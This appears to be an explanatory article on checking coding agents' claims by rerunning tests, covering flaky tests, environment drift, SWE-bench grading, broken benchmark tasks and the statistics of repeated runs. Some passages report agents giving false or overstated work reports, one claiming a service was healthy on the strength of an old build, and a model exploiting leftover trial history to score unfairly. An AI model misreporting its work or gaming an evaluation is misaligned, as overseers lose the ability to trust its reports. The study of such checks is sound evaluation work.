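# Flaky tests, changing environments and the checking of AI agents' work by re-execution

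## What it means to check an agent's work by running it again

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read a software project, edit files and run commands, then writes an account of what it did. People who delegate work to such agents seldom follow every step, so they need another way to check whether the account is true. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, separates the transcript (everything the agent wrote and did) from the outcome (the state it left things in). For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

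For software, the usual way to check the outcome of an agent's work is re-execution, which means running the submitted work, or the check on it, again to see whether the claimed result appears. The check is usually a suite of tests, small programs that call the code and compare its behaviour with what it should be. Each run returns a verdict of pass or fail. Developers use these verdicts to decide whether to accept the work, and AI companies use them to rank models and to reward them in training. Both assume that the verdict depends on the submission and little else.

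### One failed rerun, five explanations

Suppose an agent reports that it has fixed a bug and that all 52 of the project's tests pass. A colleague reruns the tests on her own machine, and one fails.

Perhaps the claim was false. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 work reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Misreported test results seem to be a small part of the problem. In a separate collection of 339 claims from cases where an agent had backed down after a user objected, 6.2% misreported the outcome of a check, while 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, sometimes alongside tests that had passed. A rerun is therefore a decent check on whether the tests pass, but a much poorer one on whether the bug is gone. For example, one agent tested a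 plugin against a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the next try. Rerunning that test would presumably have produced another pass.

The agent may also have truthfully reported the result of a flaky test, which can pass or fail on the same code. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, lists common causes: reliance on external services, time-sensitive assertions, randomly generated data, and race conditions, where the result depends on which of two concurrent operations finishes first.

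The two runs may also differ because of environment drift, which is change over time in the packages, images, services or machines a check depends on. If a project accepts any recent version of a library, the agent may have tested against Monday's release and the colleague against Tuesday's. Even specialists can find it hard to tell drift from flakiness. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) describes a task from the astronomy library Astropy whose tests were flaky on some machines and stable on others. The benchmark's maintainers could reproduce the flakiness, but not the paper's researchers, who suspected that the cause was library versions nobody had pinned.

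A fourth possibility is a difference in the build, the step that turns source code into something a computer can run. A build is reproducible if the same source, environment and instructions give bit-for-bit identical output. If the build isn't reproducible, or the two machines use different tools, the agent and the colleague may be testing different programs. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 trials in which the grader crashed on a compiled module because the agent had rebuilt it with a different version of Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. It also reports leftover compiled Python files whose size and timestamp had not changed, so the grader loaded the old code instead of the agent's fix.

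Finally, the colleague's machine may have run short of memory. This would be an infrastructure error, which is a failure caused by the machine, container or network rather than by the submitted work. Such errors are common in large evaluations. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, filtered out roughly 27% of trials because of them. The causes included crashed sandboxes, authentication errors and interruptions at the model provider.

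All five explanations predict what the colleague saw, so her one rerun cannot show which is correct. Telling them apart requires evidence that only some of them predict.

| Explanation | Would another rerun on her machine fail? | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | Yes | The agent's command log; a rerun in the agent's own environment |
| Flaky test | Sometimes | Both results on the same code in the same environment |
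| Environment drift | Yes, until something changes again | A pass after she restores the old package versions |
| Different build | Usually | A comparison of the two built programs; a pass when she tests the agent's copy |
| Memory shortage | Depends on what else is running | A system log of killed processes; a pass with more memory |

Repeating a failed run may not show why it failed. A later pass would count against the explanation that the agent made a false claim, but a second failure would leave most of the explanations possible. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, reran archived patches and found seven, all for one task from the web framework Django, whose new verdicts contradicted the archive in all six runs. The contradiction disappeared on a second machine, and they did not find the cause.

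### How SWE-bench turns a patch into a verdict

Much of the research on agents' code relies on one grading scheme, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced in *SWE-bench* (2023). SWE-bench is a set of 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each task began as a pull request (a proposed change to a project) that resolved a reported issue, changed the project's tests and was merged by the maintainers. The researchers split each change into the tests and the rest, which is called the reference patch or gold patch and serves as the task's known correct fix.

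They then ran the tests once without the reference patch and once with it, and kept two lists:

- **Fail-to-pass tests** failed before the fix and passed after it. They are meant to show that the agent has resolved the issue.
- **Pass-to-pass tests** passed both times. They are there to catch a patch that breaks something else.

The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. An agent receives the text of the issue and a snapshot of the repository (the project's files) from just before the fix, and it returns a patch, a file that specifies which lines to add and remove. The grader restores the snapshot, installs the project, adds the tests from the original pull request, applies the agent's patch, runs the tests and reads each test's status from the log. If F is the set of fail-to-pass tests and P the set of pass-to-pass tests, the rule is:

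resolved = every test in F and every test in P has the status "pass"

A test that is missing from the log counts as failed.

This rule is so strict that one unstable test among 52 is enough to reject a correct patch. A crash that cuts the log short gets the same verdict as a bad fix. The test lists come from only one run before the reference patch and one run after it, so a flaky test that happened to fail and then pass could have entered the fail-to-pass list.

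The original version of SWE-bench's grader ran in Python environments that the researchers set up by hand, one for each release version of a project. The current grader uses Docker containers, which are isolated environments that start from a stored image of all the necessary files. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* describes three layers of images: a base with the language and tools, an environment layer with the project's dependencies, and an instance layer for the single task. A pinned image is one identified by a hash of its content (a short fingerprint that changes if any file does), so later runs use the same files.

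Pinning fixes the files, but Ding and colleagues point out that a verdict also depends on the network, the program that fetches dependencies, and the limits on processor, memory and time. A hermetic build or test can use only its declared inputs and has no network access. Much agent grading is not hermetic. For example, the maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, kept the network open during grading because some tasks in the Go language download modules while the tests run.

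Graders also differ in how they treat runs that fail for reasons outside the agent's work. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* lists separate counts for "likely infrastructure failures", such as a browser that never started, and for "ambiguous failures", which either the environment or the patch could have caused. Both stay in the totals. *InfraDev* (2026), a benchmark of work on AI infrastructure, excludes such faults and counts them separately. The same crash can therefore lower an agent's score on one benchmark but not on another.

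The SWE-bench guide also describes a more mundane problem. The grader stores results under a label that the user chooses for the run. If someone repeats an evaluation under the same label, the grader returns the stored result without running anything, even if the patch has changed, so the second verdict does not confirm the first.

### Repeating the check, the build or the whole attempt

"Run it again" can refer to three different operations, and each bears on a different claim.

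Repeating the check on a fixed submission means grading the agent's patch again without changing it. This tests the claim that the patch earns a particular verdict under a particular check. If the verdict changes, the cause must lie in the tests, the build or the environment, since the patch is the same. The colleague in the example was attempting this, but she also changed the environment by using her own machine.

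Repeating the build checks whether a program came from its claimed source code. Tests alone can miss a mismatch between the two. In one case that Yang and colleagues collected, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy, but the health result was for an older version of the code, and the new build had not yet started. If the build was reproducible, a second party could rebuild the program from the new source, compare it with the one in service and find the mismatch.

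Repeating the whole attempt means giving the agent the task again and letting it produce a new patch. Anthropic calls each attempt a trial and recommends running several, because a model's output varies between runs. This tests whether the agent can solve this kind of task, or whether it does so most of the time. The result of a new attempt does not show whether the original patch was correct. For example, an agent that solves a task three times in four will sometimes fail on a second attempt after producing a good patch on the first.

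Trials are also informative only if each starts in a clean environment. Anthropic warns that leftover files or a shared memory limit can make several trials fail together, so that a single fault looks like consistent evidence about the agent. Shared state can also inflate an agent's results. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic's model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier trials.

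### Repeatable verdicts that are wrong

If all these sources of variation are gone and a check returns the same verdict on every run, it is repeatable, but it may still be wrong. Under Dan and colleagues' demanding definition, a valid task passes every solution that does what the instruction asks and fails all others. A check can miss this standard by passing a wrong submission (false acceptance) or failing a correct one (false rejection).

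SWE-Bench Pro shows the gap between the two properties most clearly. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended it as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human engineers had screened. In July, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI reviewed those in two ways. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, marked 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the public set). Human engineers, five to a task, marked 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%.

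The problems fell mainly into four categories:

- **Overly strict tests** insist on details of implementation that the prompt never specified, and so reject working solutions.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce.
- **Low-coverage tests** examine too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- **Misleading prompts** point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

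Rerunning the tests fixes none of these problems, and none of them is flakiness. Dan and colleagues describe a task that involved scanning the applications installed on a Mac. Agents that followed the instruction reported the name "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample", because the reference patch removed the ending and the instruction didn't mention this. The test will reject those patches on every run. In another task, the tests covered only the error paths of a new cache, so a function that always returned "false" could pass every time.

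Flakiness is probably absent from the list partly because the benchmark's makers had already screened for it. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) ran the reference tests for *SWE-Bench Pro* several times in each environment and dropped any problem that did not pass consistently. OpenAI audited tasks that had passed this screen and still judged about three in ten of them broken.

Tests can reject correct work as well as accept incomplete work, so a score is hard to correct by simple subtraction. OpenAI noted that the best models' pass rate on the public tasks had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of that rate must come from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be correct solutions that happened to meet an unstated requirement, and others may be incomplete work that passed because the tests checked too little.

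Re-running tests provides even weaker evidence when the agent wrote them, as it may well have for some of the 52 in the opening example. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran agent-written test suites against both buggy and patched code on 619 tasks, and checked whether each suite reproduced the issue, accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones. The best configuration reproduced the expected change from fail to pass on 59.29% of tasks, but met all three requirements on only 9.21%.

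Invalid tasks need editing or removal. For the revised SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. When engineers corrected an instruction in response to a flag, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference patch had to solve the task from the new text alone. None of the five systems tested had solved the Mac task, but all five did once its instruction mentioned the missing ending.

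Their count also includes 247 tasks whose main fault lay in the grading setup or the container, a class of defect that OpenAI's four categories leave out. In 16 of these, the list of required tests named a whole file, so any unrelated or flaky failure in that file would cause a correct patch to be rejected. Several consistent runs of the reference patch don't rule this out, because a test that rarely fails can easily pass a handful of times in a row.

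## How much repeated runs can prove

One pass and one failure on the same code in the same environment prove that a test is flaky. Repeated passes can't prove that a test isn't flaky, but they make a high failure rate less plausible. Ruling out a low rate takes a great many passes. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can start by assuming that each run has the same chance of failure and doesn't affect the next, though real runs often break these assumptions.

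### The chance of catching a flaky test

Suppose a test fails spuriously, for reasons that have nothing to do with the submitted work, with probability f. All n runs fail with probability f^n, and all n pass with probability (1 − f)^n. In every other case the runs disagree and expose the test, so:

chance of seeing both outcomes = 1 − f^n − (1 − f)^n

If a flaky test's failure rate f is 1%, three runs have about a 3% chance of producing both a pass and a failure (1 − 0.000001 − 0.970299). A benchmark maker who screens each task with three runs would miss about 97 in 100 such tests. Catching one with 95% probability takes 299 runs, the smallest n for which 0.99^n is at most 0.05.

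Many flaky tests fail less often than that. For *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025), Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues ran the test suite of the quantum computing library Qiskit 10,000 times for each of 23 releases. The median flaky test failed about nine times in 10,000 runs. For a test that fails once in 1,000 runs, they put the chance of detection at 4.9% with 50 runs, 9.5% with 100 and 63.2% with 1,000. For a test that fails once in 10,000 runs, the chance is only 9.5% with 1,000 runs.

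These figures assume that the failure rate f is known. In practice someone has to estimate it, and estimates are poor when failures are rare. Kim and colleagues allow for this by using the low end of a 95% confidence interval for f. A test that failed once in 10,000 runs might have a true failure rate as low as 0.00177%, and at that rate it takes about 169,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. For a test that failed 100 times in 10,000 runs, the same method gives 363 runs, not many more than the 299 needed when the rate is known to be 1%.

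Checking a failure takes far fewer runs than checking a pass. Most flaky tests pass most of the time, so if a failure was spurious, the next run will probably pass. In *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python*, Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues (2021) ran each test 400 times to estimate how many runs each kind of check needs, excluding tests whose result depended on the order of execution or on faults in the test machines. A typical flaky test among the rest needed 170 runs for a 95% chance of being exposed, which corresponds to a failure rate of roughly 1.7%. When such a test had just failed, one rerun was usually enough to get a pass with the same confidence. A few reruns can therefore cast doubt on a failure, but they do little to confirm a pass, which is mostly what people are trying to do when they check an agent's report of success.

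### From one test to a whole suite

Whether a patch passes usually depends on many tests. If k tests each fail spuriously with probability f, all of them pass with probability (1 − f)^k. A thousand tests that each fail 0.1% of the time all pass in 36.8% of runs, and at least one fails in the other 63% or so. At the same failure rate, a correct patch for the median SWE-bench task, which has 52 tests, would pass about 95% of runs.

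This calculation assumes that the tests fail independently. In *Systemic Flakiness*, Parry and Kapfhammer (2025) found that 75% of the flaky tests they analysed belonged to clusters that tend to fail together, averaging 13.5 tests each. If three quarters of the thousand tests always failed in groups of that size, the suite would fail in about 26% of runs instead of 63%, though each failed run would tend to include more failed tests.

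### Three rules for accepting a patch

Since a single run can reject a correct patch, it is natural to run the check several times and combine the verdicts. Take a correct patch that passes 95% of runs, as in the 52-test example, and a wrong one that passes 2%, perhaps because its bug is a race condition that occasionally goes the right way. If p is a patch's chance of passing one run, three simple rules accept it with these probabilities:

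- **Any of five:** 1 − (1 − p)^5
- **All of five:** p^5
- **Two of three:** 3p²(1 − p) + p³

The last column of the table adds a wrong patch that passes half the time.

| Rule | Accepts the correct patch (95%) | Accepts the wrong patch (2%) | Accepts a wrong patch that passes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 95% | 2% | 50% |
| Any of five | over 99.9% | 9.6% | 96.9% |
| All of five | 77.4% | almost never | 3.1% |
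| Two of three | 99.3% | 0.1% | 50% |

According to Gruber and colleagues, developers most often deal with flakiness by rerunning a failed test several times and accepting a single pass, which is close to "any of five". This rule does little harm when most submissions are correct. But suppose that 900 of 1,000 patches are wrong, and that each wrong patch passes 2% of the time. "Any of five" accepts all or nearly all of the 100 correct patches along with about 86 wrong ones, so almost half of the accepted work is bad. "Two of three" accepts about one wrong patch. If an agent could rerun the test as often as it liked until it got a pass, it would have a better than even chance of getting a wrong patch accepted within 35 runs.

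"All of five" has the opposite fault and rejects nearly a quarter of correct patches. "Two of three" does well on both counts here, but only because the two pass rates lie far apart, on either side of 50%. Ding and colleagues used this majority rule when they compared new verdicts with archived ones. For a patch that passes half the time, a majority vote is no better than a single run.

These rules can't identify what caused an occasional failure. Gruber and colleagues point out that the cause may lie in the code under test, in which case retrying hides a real bug. A patch that crashes the program once in 20 runs has the same 95% pass rate as a correct patch with unstable tests, and the "two of three" rule accepts either one 99.3% of the time. One remedy is to run the reference patch under the same conditions. If it never fails in a fairly large number of runs, the agent's patch is the more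 likely cause.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the reference patch passes all n of its runs. If its true failure rate were f, a record that clean would occur with probability (1 − f)^n. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − f)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives the highest rate that survives:

upper bound on f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

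After three clean runs the bound is 63%, so three passes rule out very little. It falls to 26% after ten runs and 4.95% after 59. Getting it below 3% takes 99 runs, and getting it below 1% takes 299, the same number as before because the equation is the same. For larger n, the bound is close to 3/n.

After 59 clean runs, the 4.95% bound means only that a higher failure rate would probably have produced at least one failure. It doesn't estimate the true rate, which may well be zero.

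The same formula works for a set of different patches if each counts as one draw. Ding and colleagues tested whether switching off the network during SWE-Bench Pro grading would make the grader reject patches it had previously accepted, and whether such losses reached 3%. The change affected the setup for 59 of the patches they could evaluate, and the grader still accepted all 59. That result is consistent with a loss rate of up to 4.95%, so they could not rule out 3%. To do so, they would have needed 99 patches without a loss.

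### Stopping once the evidence is strong enough

Any plan that fixes the number of runs in advance spends too many on easy cases. A patch that fails its first four runs is unlikely to be one that passes 95% of the time, and a fifth run adds little. But someone who looks at the results after every run and stops when they look good will be wrong more often than the stated error rate. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that permits a look after every run and still controls the errors. It is known as the sequential probability ratio test, and it works as follows:

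1. Choose the two pass rates to tell apart, p₁ for a correct patch and p₀ for a wrong one. Choose the acceptable error rates too: α for accepting a wrong patch and β for rejecting a correct one.
2. Start with a ratio of 1. After each pass, multiply it by p₁/p₀. After each failure, multiply it by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀).
3. Accept the patch once the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, reject it once the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise run the check again.

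The ratio measures how much more likely a correct patch is than a wrong one to produce the verdicts so far. With both error rates at 1%, the thresholds are 99 for acceptance and 1/99 for rejection. A correct patch is therefore at least 99 times as likely as a wrong one to produce any sequence of verdicts that ends in acceptance. This means the chance of accepting a wrong patch is at most 1/99 of the chance of accepting a correct one, or about 1%. The same argument applies to rejections.

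For pass rates of 95% and 2%, each pass multiplies the ratio by 47.5. One pass does not reach the threshold, but two raise the ratio to 2,256, well above it. Two failures lower it to about 1/384, so two runs that agree are enough to decide either way. If the first two runs disagree, the ratio is 2.4 and testing continues.

Separating a 95% pass rate from a 50% one is much harder. Each pass multiplies the ratio by only 1.9, so seven passes bring it to 89, just short of the level needed for acceptance. Without a failure, acceptance takes eight passes, and a correct patch has about a 66% chance of passing eight times in a row. One failure divides the ratio by ten and raises the requirement to 11 passes. On average, a correct patch needs about ten runs. A plan with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates would need 17 runs and would accept a patch that passed at least 14 of them.

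The number of runs needed therefore depends heavily on how often a wrong patch might pass, and someone has to decide that rate before testing begins. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), which applies sequential methods to model evaluation, lists this among these methods' limitations, since setting such margins often takes statistical or domain expertise. It also notes that the stopping point depends on the results, so two evaluations of the same model may stop at different points. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach, in which the conclusion depends on the data and a prior belief about the pass rate, but not on the rule that ended data collection.

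### AgentAssay: Wald's test applied to agents

Stopping early saves more when each run is expensive. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies Wald's test to whether an agent has got worse after a change to its prompt, tools or model. This requires repeating the agent's whole attempt, not just the check on one submission. Bhardwaj puts the price of a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so running 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for every change.

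AgentAssay compares two hypotheses: that the agent's pass rate is at least some threshold θ, and that it is at most θ − δ, where δ is the smallest drop worth detecting. Testing continues until the likelihood ratio crosses one of Wald's thresholds. The tool can also run a fixed number of trials and return "pass" if the whole confidence interval for the pass rate is at or above θ, "fail" if the whole interval is below θ, and "inconclusive" otherwise. For example, an agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 trials has an interval of roughly 79% to 96%, so the verdict for a θ of 85% is "inconclusive", even though the observed rate is 90%. At the same observed rate, 200 trials are just enough for a pass.

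With a threshold of 90%, a drop of ten points, a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a missed regression, Bhardwaj's formulas give an average of about 54 trials, whether the agent's true rate is 90% or 80%. A fixed-size test needs around 100, so in theory the method cuts the number of trials by nearly half when the two rates are this close. The paper's worked example gives 34 trials for the 80% case, but that does not follow from its formula.

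The saving was larger in the experiment. Bhardwaj compared the two methods on ten combinations of model and task type, with 25 repetitions of each, and the sequential test stopped after 22 trials instead of 100. But every agent passed every trial. The sequential test always stopped at 22, presumably because that is the fewest consecutive passes that reach the threshold. The experiment therefore shows how much the method saves on an agent that always succeeds, but not whether it catches a fall in the pass rate.

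Bhardwaj also tested a "behavioural fingerprint", a set of numbers describing each run's tool use, length, errors and cost. With the fingerprint added, the sequential test detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while it detected none using pass rates alone. This could be a useful early warning, but an agent can change how it works without getting worse. Experiments with deliberately damaged agents were still in preparation.

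### When runs share a fault

All of these formulas multiply the probabilities of separate runs, which is valid only if the runs are independent. Suppose that 5% of the machines in a pool have a full disk and fail every run, while the rest never fail. A run on a random machine then fails 5% of the time. But 100 runs on one machine all give the same result, so the problem never shows up as flakiness, and the last 99 runs add no information about the pool. If that machine's disk isn't full, the zero-failure formula puts the failure rate below 2.95%, although the pool's actual rate is 5%.

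Usually the dependence is only partial. If every pair of runs has correlation ρ, then n runs estimate the failure rate about as precisely as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. A hundred runs are then equivalent to about nine independent runs if the correlation is 0.1, and about two if it is 0.5. If only runs on the same machine are correlated, spreading them across machines helps. At a correlation of 0.5, ten runs on each of ten machines are equivalent to about 18 independent runs.

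Gruber and colleagues' data suggest that this matters in practice. They divided 200 of their runs into ten batches of 20. Each batch ran without interruption on one machine, and the batches ran hours apart on different machines. For 28% of the flaky tests, the verdict changed between batches but never within one. Someone who reran one of these tests 20 times in a row would have seen 20 identical verdicts. The causes included failed dependency installations, permission errors and full disks. The Django task from Ding and colleagues' reruns fits the same pattern, since its verdicts held through six runs on one machine but not on a second.

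Kim and colleagues list subtler links between runs, such as warm file caches, changes in processor speed and competition from other jobs. They warn that clustered failures can leave longer clean stretches than the formula predicts, so a number of runs calculated from it may be too small. Listing every shared cause in advance is hard. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a textbook on concurrent software, describes a computer that sometimes failed because air conditioners drew so much power at startup that its voltage dropped.

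Shared faults also remove the benefit of the acceptance rules. If three runs always agree, "two of three" accepts the correct patch 95% of the time and the wrong one 2% of the time, as a single run would. With Wald's test, eight passes that are copies of one pass justify a ratio of only 1.9, but the test would calculate 170 and accept the patch.

Model providers can also make repeated runs of an agent depend on each other. Bhardwaj notes that some providers store responses and return them when they receive the same input again, so a second trial may partly be a copy of the first. A provider may also update the model halfway through a test, and *Knowing When to Stop* warns that such drift can invalidate a decision to stop. Bhardwaj suggests varying the random seeds, shuffling the order of trials and keeping the testing period short. These steps should help, but AgentAssay's error guarantees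 still assume independent trials.

Even when the runs are sound, it may be unclear what counts as one independent observation. The 59 patches in Ding and colleagues' test came from 25 tasks, and patches for the same task often need the same dependencies. If the tasks are the independent units, the upper bound on the share with a rejection is 11.29% of tasks instead of 4.95% of patches. Running every patch a hundred times would lower neither bound, because it would add no new patches or tasks.

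## Experiments that rerun test suites many times

The most direct way to measure flakiness is to run whole test suites repeatedly on unchanged code and look for tests that sometimes pass and sometimes fail. Gruber and colleagues did this for 22,352 projects from PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, running each project's tests 200 times in a fixed order and 200 times in shuffled orders. Of 876,186 tests, 7,571 (0.86%) both passed and failed, and these came from 1,006 projects (4.5%).

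The researchers used the pattern of failures to sort the flaky tests roughly by cause. About 59% changed their verdict only when the order changed. Another 28% were flaky because of the machine and installation faults that show up only between batches of runs. The other 13%, or 952 tests, were unstable even when the order and the machine stayed the same. The researchers read 100 of these, each from a different project, and traced 42 to the network, 37 to randomness, seven to file access, and ten to waiting, threads or the clock.

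This sorting can mislabel a test that rarely fails as order-dependent, if it happens to fail once in the shuffled runs and never in the fixed ones. The mix of causes also varies by language. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (Hashemi, Tahir and Rasheed, 2022), which examined developers' fixes instead of rerunning tests, found that the most common causes involved threads and waiting.

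### How a test comes to give two verdicts

Order dependence arises when tests share something that one of them changes, such as a variable, a file or a database. Suppose an online shop has these two tests:

```python
settings = {"currency": "EUR"}

def test_price():
    assert show_price(5, settings) == "5 EUR"

def test_switch_to_dollars():
    settings["currency"] = "USD"
    assert show_price(5, settings) == "5 USD"
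```

Both pass in this order. In the opposite order, the dollar test leaves the currency changed and `test_price` fails, although the code is the same. Researchers call `test_price` a victim and the dollar test a polluter. A "brittle" test passes only if an earlier test has set something up for it, such as a database connection. Gruber and colleagues ran each order-dependent test alone to distinguish victims, which pass when run alone, from brittle tests, which fail. They counted 3,168 victims and 738 brittle tests, and could not analyse the remaining 555.

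A fixed order hides the problem only until someone adds or removes a test. An agent that adds a test file to a project can therefore break a test it never edited.

The other causes are easier to picture, and most of the following examples come from Gruber and colleagues' sample:

- **Network.** A library that turns addresses into coordinates asks an online service for the answer. Its test fails whenever the service takes more than ten seconds to reply.
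- **Randomness.** A test shuffles a deck of cards and checks that the top card has changed. A fair shuffle leaves the same card on top about 2% of the time.
- **Time.** A test schedules a job for every five minutes and requires the next run to be at least one second away. It fails if it happens to start in the last second before a run, which is about one chance in 300.
- **Waiting.** A test starts an operation in the background and allows 0.01 seconds for it to finish. On a busy machine that may not be enough.
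- **Threads.** Two parts of a program each add one to a shared counter. If both read the value 5 before either writes, both write 6, and a test that expects 7 fails.
- **Unordered collections.** A test compares the files in an archive with the list "a.txt, b.txt", but the function that lists them doesn't guarantee any order. Python's sets behave similarly. Since version 3.3, Python has by default randomised the hash values that determine their order, for security reasons.

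Some tests fit several of these categories. Gruber and colleagues put the archive test under unordered collections, but noted that it could equally count as a file-access problem or as a test that is too strict about what it accepts. The share of tests attributed to each cause therefore depends partly on judgment.

### What ten thousand runs add

Even 400 runs per test missed many flaky tests. Gruber and colleagues estimated that their 200 fixed-order runs had exposed at least 61% of the tests that are flaky for reasons other than order or infrastructure. They estimated that ten reruns would find no more than 33% of these tests and 54% of the order-dependent ones. Shuffling exposes order dependence in relatively few runs, with 31 shuffled runs giving 95% confidence for a typical order-dependent test, compared with the 170 fixed-order runs needed for the rest.

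Earlier researchers had estimated such numbers from how many runs it took for a test to have both passed and failed. That method depends heavily on luck and ignores all later runs. Gruber and colleagues instead used each test's pass rate over all its runs.

For *FlakeFlagger* (2021), Alshammari, Morris and colleagues ran the test suites of 24 Java projects 10,000 times each, always in the usual order, and deleted temporary files and rebooted the machine between runs. The runs took more than five years of computing time and exposed 811 flaky tests. The team estimated that ten runs would have found only 26% of these, 100 runs 45%, and 1,000 runs 67%. About a third of the flaky tests failed in ten or fewer of the 10,000 runs. Kim and colleagues modelled their Qiskit experiment on this design, and it took about 70 CPU-years.

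| Study | Software | Runs of each suite | Flaky tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gruber and colleagues | 22,352 Python projects | 200 fixed, 200 shuffled | 7,571 of 876,186 | 0.86% |
| Alshammari and colleagues | 24 Java projects | 10,000 | 811 of 22,245 | 3.6% |
| Kim and colleagues | 23 releases of Qiskit | 10,000 per release | 62 of 27,026 | 0.23% |

The figures in the last column depend too much on the choice of projects to support a comparison of languages. Alshammari and colleagues chose projects that were already part of research on flaky tests, and four of the 24 supplied 65% of the flaky tests they found. In one of these, the storage system Alluxio, 116 of 187 tests were flaky. The median project in the Python study had only three tests. So no single base rate can be applied to a new project. Much flakiness is too rare for ordinary testing to reveal, and that finding generalizes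 better than the rates do.

Ten thousand runs also missed flaky tests that two earlier teams had reported in the same versions of some of these projects. Alshammari and colleagues saw only 10 of the first team's 20 tests and 28 of the second team's 70 fail intermittently. They checked the second team's logs by hand and confirmed that the tests they had missed were flaky.

They concluded that more reruns would have exposed those tests, but a difference between the machines seems a more likely explanation for most of them. If a test has at least a 5% chance of passing all 10,000 runs, it fails at most about 0.03% of the time. The second team typically ran each suite fewer than 100 times, so it would have had at most a 3% chance of seeing such a test fail.

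### Tests that fail together

Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues used the records of these 10,000 runs to see which tests failed in the same runs. For each pair of tests, they took all the runs in which at least one failed and calculated the share in which only one did. This share, the Jaccard distance, is 0 if two tests always fail together and 1 if they never do. If one test fails in three runs and another fails in the same three and two more, the distance is 2/5, or 0.4. They then grouped tests with small distances between them.

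Of the 810 flaky tests analysed, 606 fell into 45 clusters. The clusters came from ten of the 22 projects, and the largest cluster had 113 tests. In one cluster, two login tests from the Apache project Ambari failed in exactly the same eight runs out of 10,000, each time with a refused connection. If the two tests had failed independently, the chance of this complete overlap would have been less than one in 10^27.

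Four researchers read the error messages to find what the tests in each cluster had in common. They found network problems in 25 clusters and an unreliable external dependency in 14. In one case, tests for the WildFly application server relied on an external web server that sometimes returned errors. In another, the failures seemed to occur because the build did not always install the same version of the Spring Framework before each run. This is environment drift, and it occurred even though the experiment used the same machine set-up and rebooted before every run.

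The 810 flaky tests amount to about 250 separate patterns of failure, if each of the 45 clusters counts as one pattern and so does each of the 204 tests outside them. If 30 tests fail at once when someone checks an agent's patch, that may be no stronger evidence against the patch than a single failure, because one refused connection could explain all 30.

### The same tests on a slower machine

A test's failure rate also depends on the machine. In *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests*, Silva, Gruber and colleagues (2023) ran the test suites of 52 Java, JavaScript and Python projects on four processor cores with 16 GiB of memory. They then cut the processor to a tenth of a core, cut the memory to 0.5 GiB, or slowed the disk or network, and tried every combination of these limits. They ran each suite 300 times in each configuration. They called a flaky test "resource-affected"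 if its failure rate under some limit differed from its normal rate by more than chance would explain.

By this definition, 283 of the 608 flaky tests (46.5%) were resource-affected. Only 86 tests had been flaky with full resources, but part of the increase comes from repetition, since each suite ran 300 times without limits and 4,500 times with them. The 46.5% figure is sounder because it is based on failure rates over equal numbers of runs. Limiting only the processor affected 109 tests, and limiting only memory affected 64, most of them from a single Python project. Limiting network speed affected one.

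One of the Java tests checks a sandbox, a program that runs other code within set limits on processor time and memory. It failed twice in 300 runs with full resources, 18 times with 0.5 GiB of memory and 80 times with a tenth of a processor core. A benchmark maker who screened it with three runs would have about a 2% chance of exposing it as flaky with full resources and a 59% chance with a tenth of a core. If a company screens its tasks on idle machines and then grades thousands of patches on crowded ones, tests that looked stable may reject correct work.

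Researchers have also tried to exploit this effect by overloading the machine so that flaky tests fail sooner. Leal, Silva and Teixeira (2026), in *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects*, give an example where this works. A test sleeps for one second and then requires the measured time to be within 10 milliseconds of one second. It passed all 100 runs on an unloaded machine and failed six of 100 under load.

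But this was an exception. They ran each of 137 tests that Gruber and colleagues had found flaky 100 times with the extra load and 100 times without it. The loaded runs exposed 37.2% of the tests as flaky and the plain runs 35.8%, a difference well within chance. Load makes tight deadlines harder to meet, but it doesn't change the odds of failure in a test that depends on random values.

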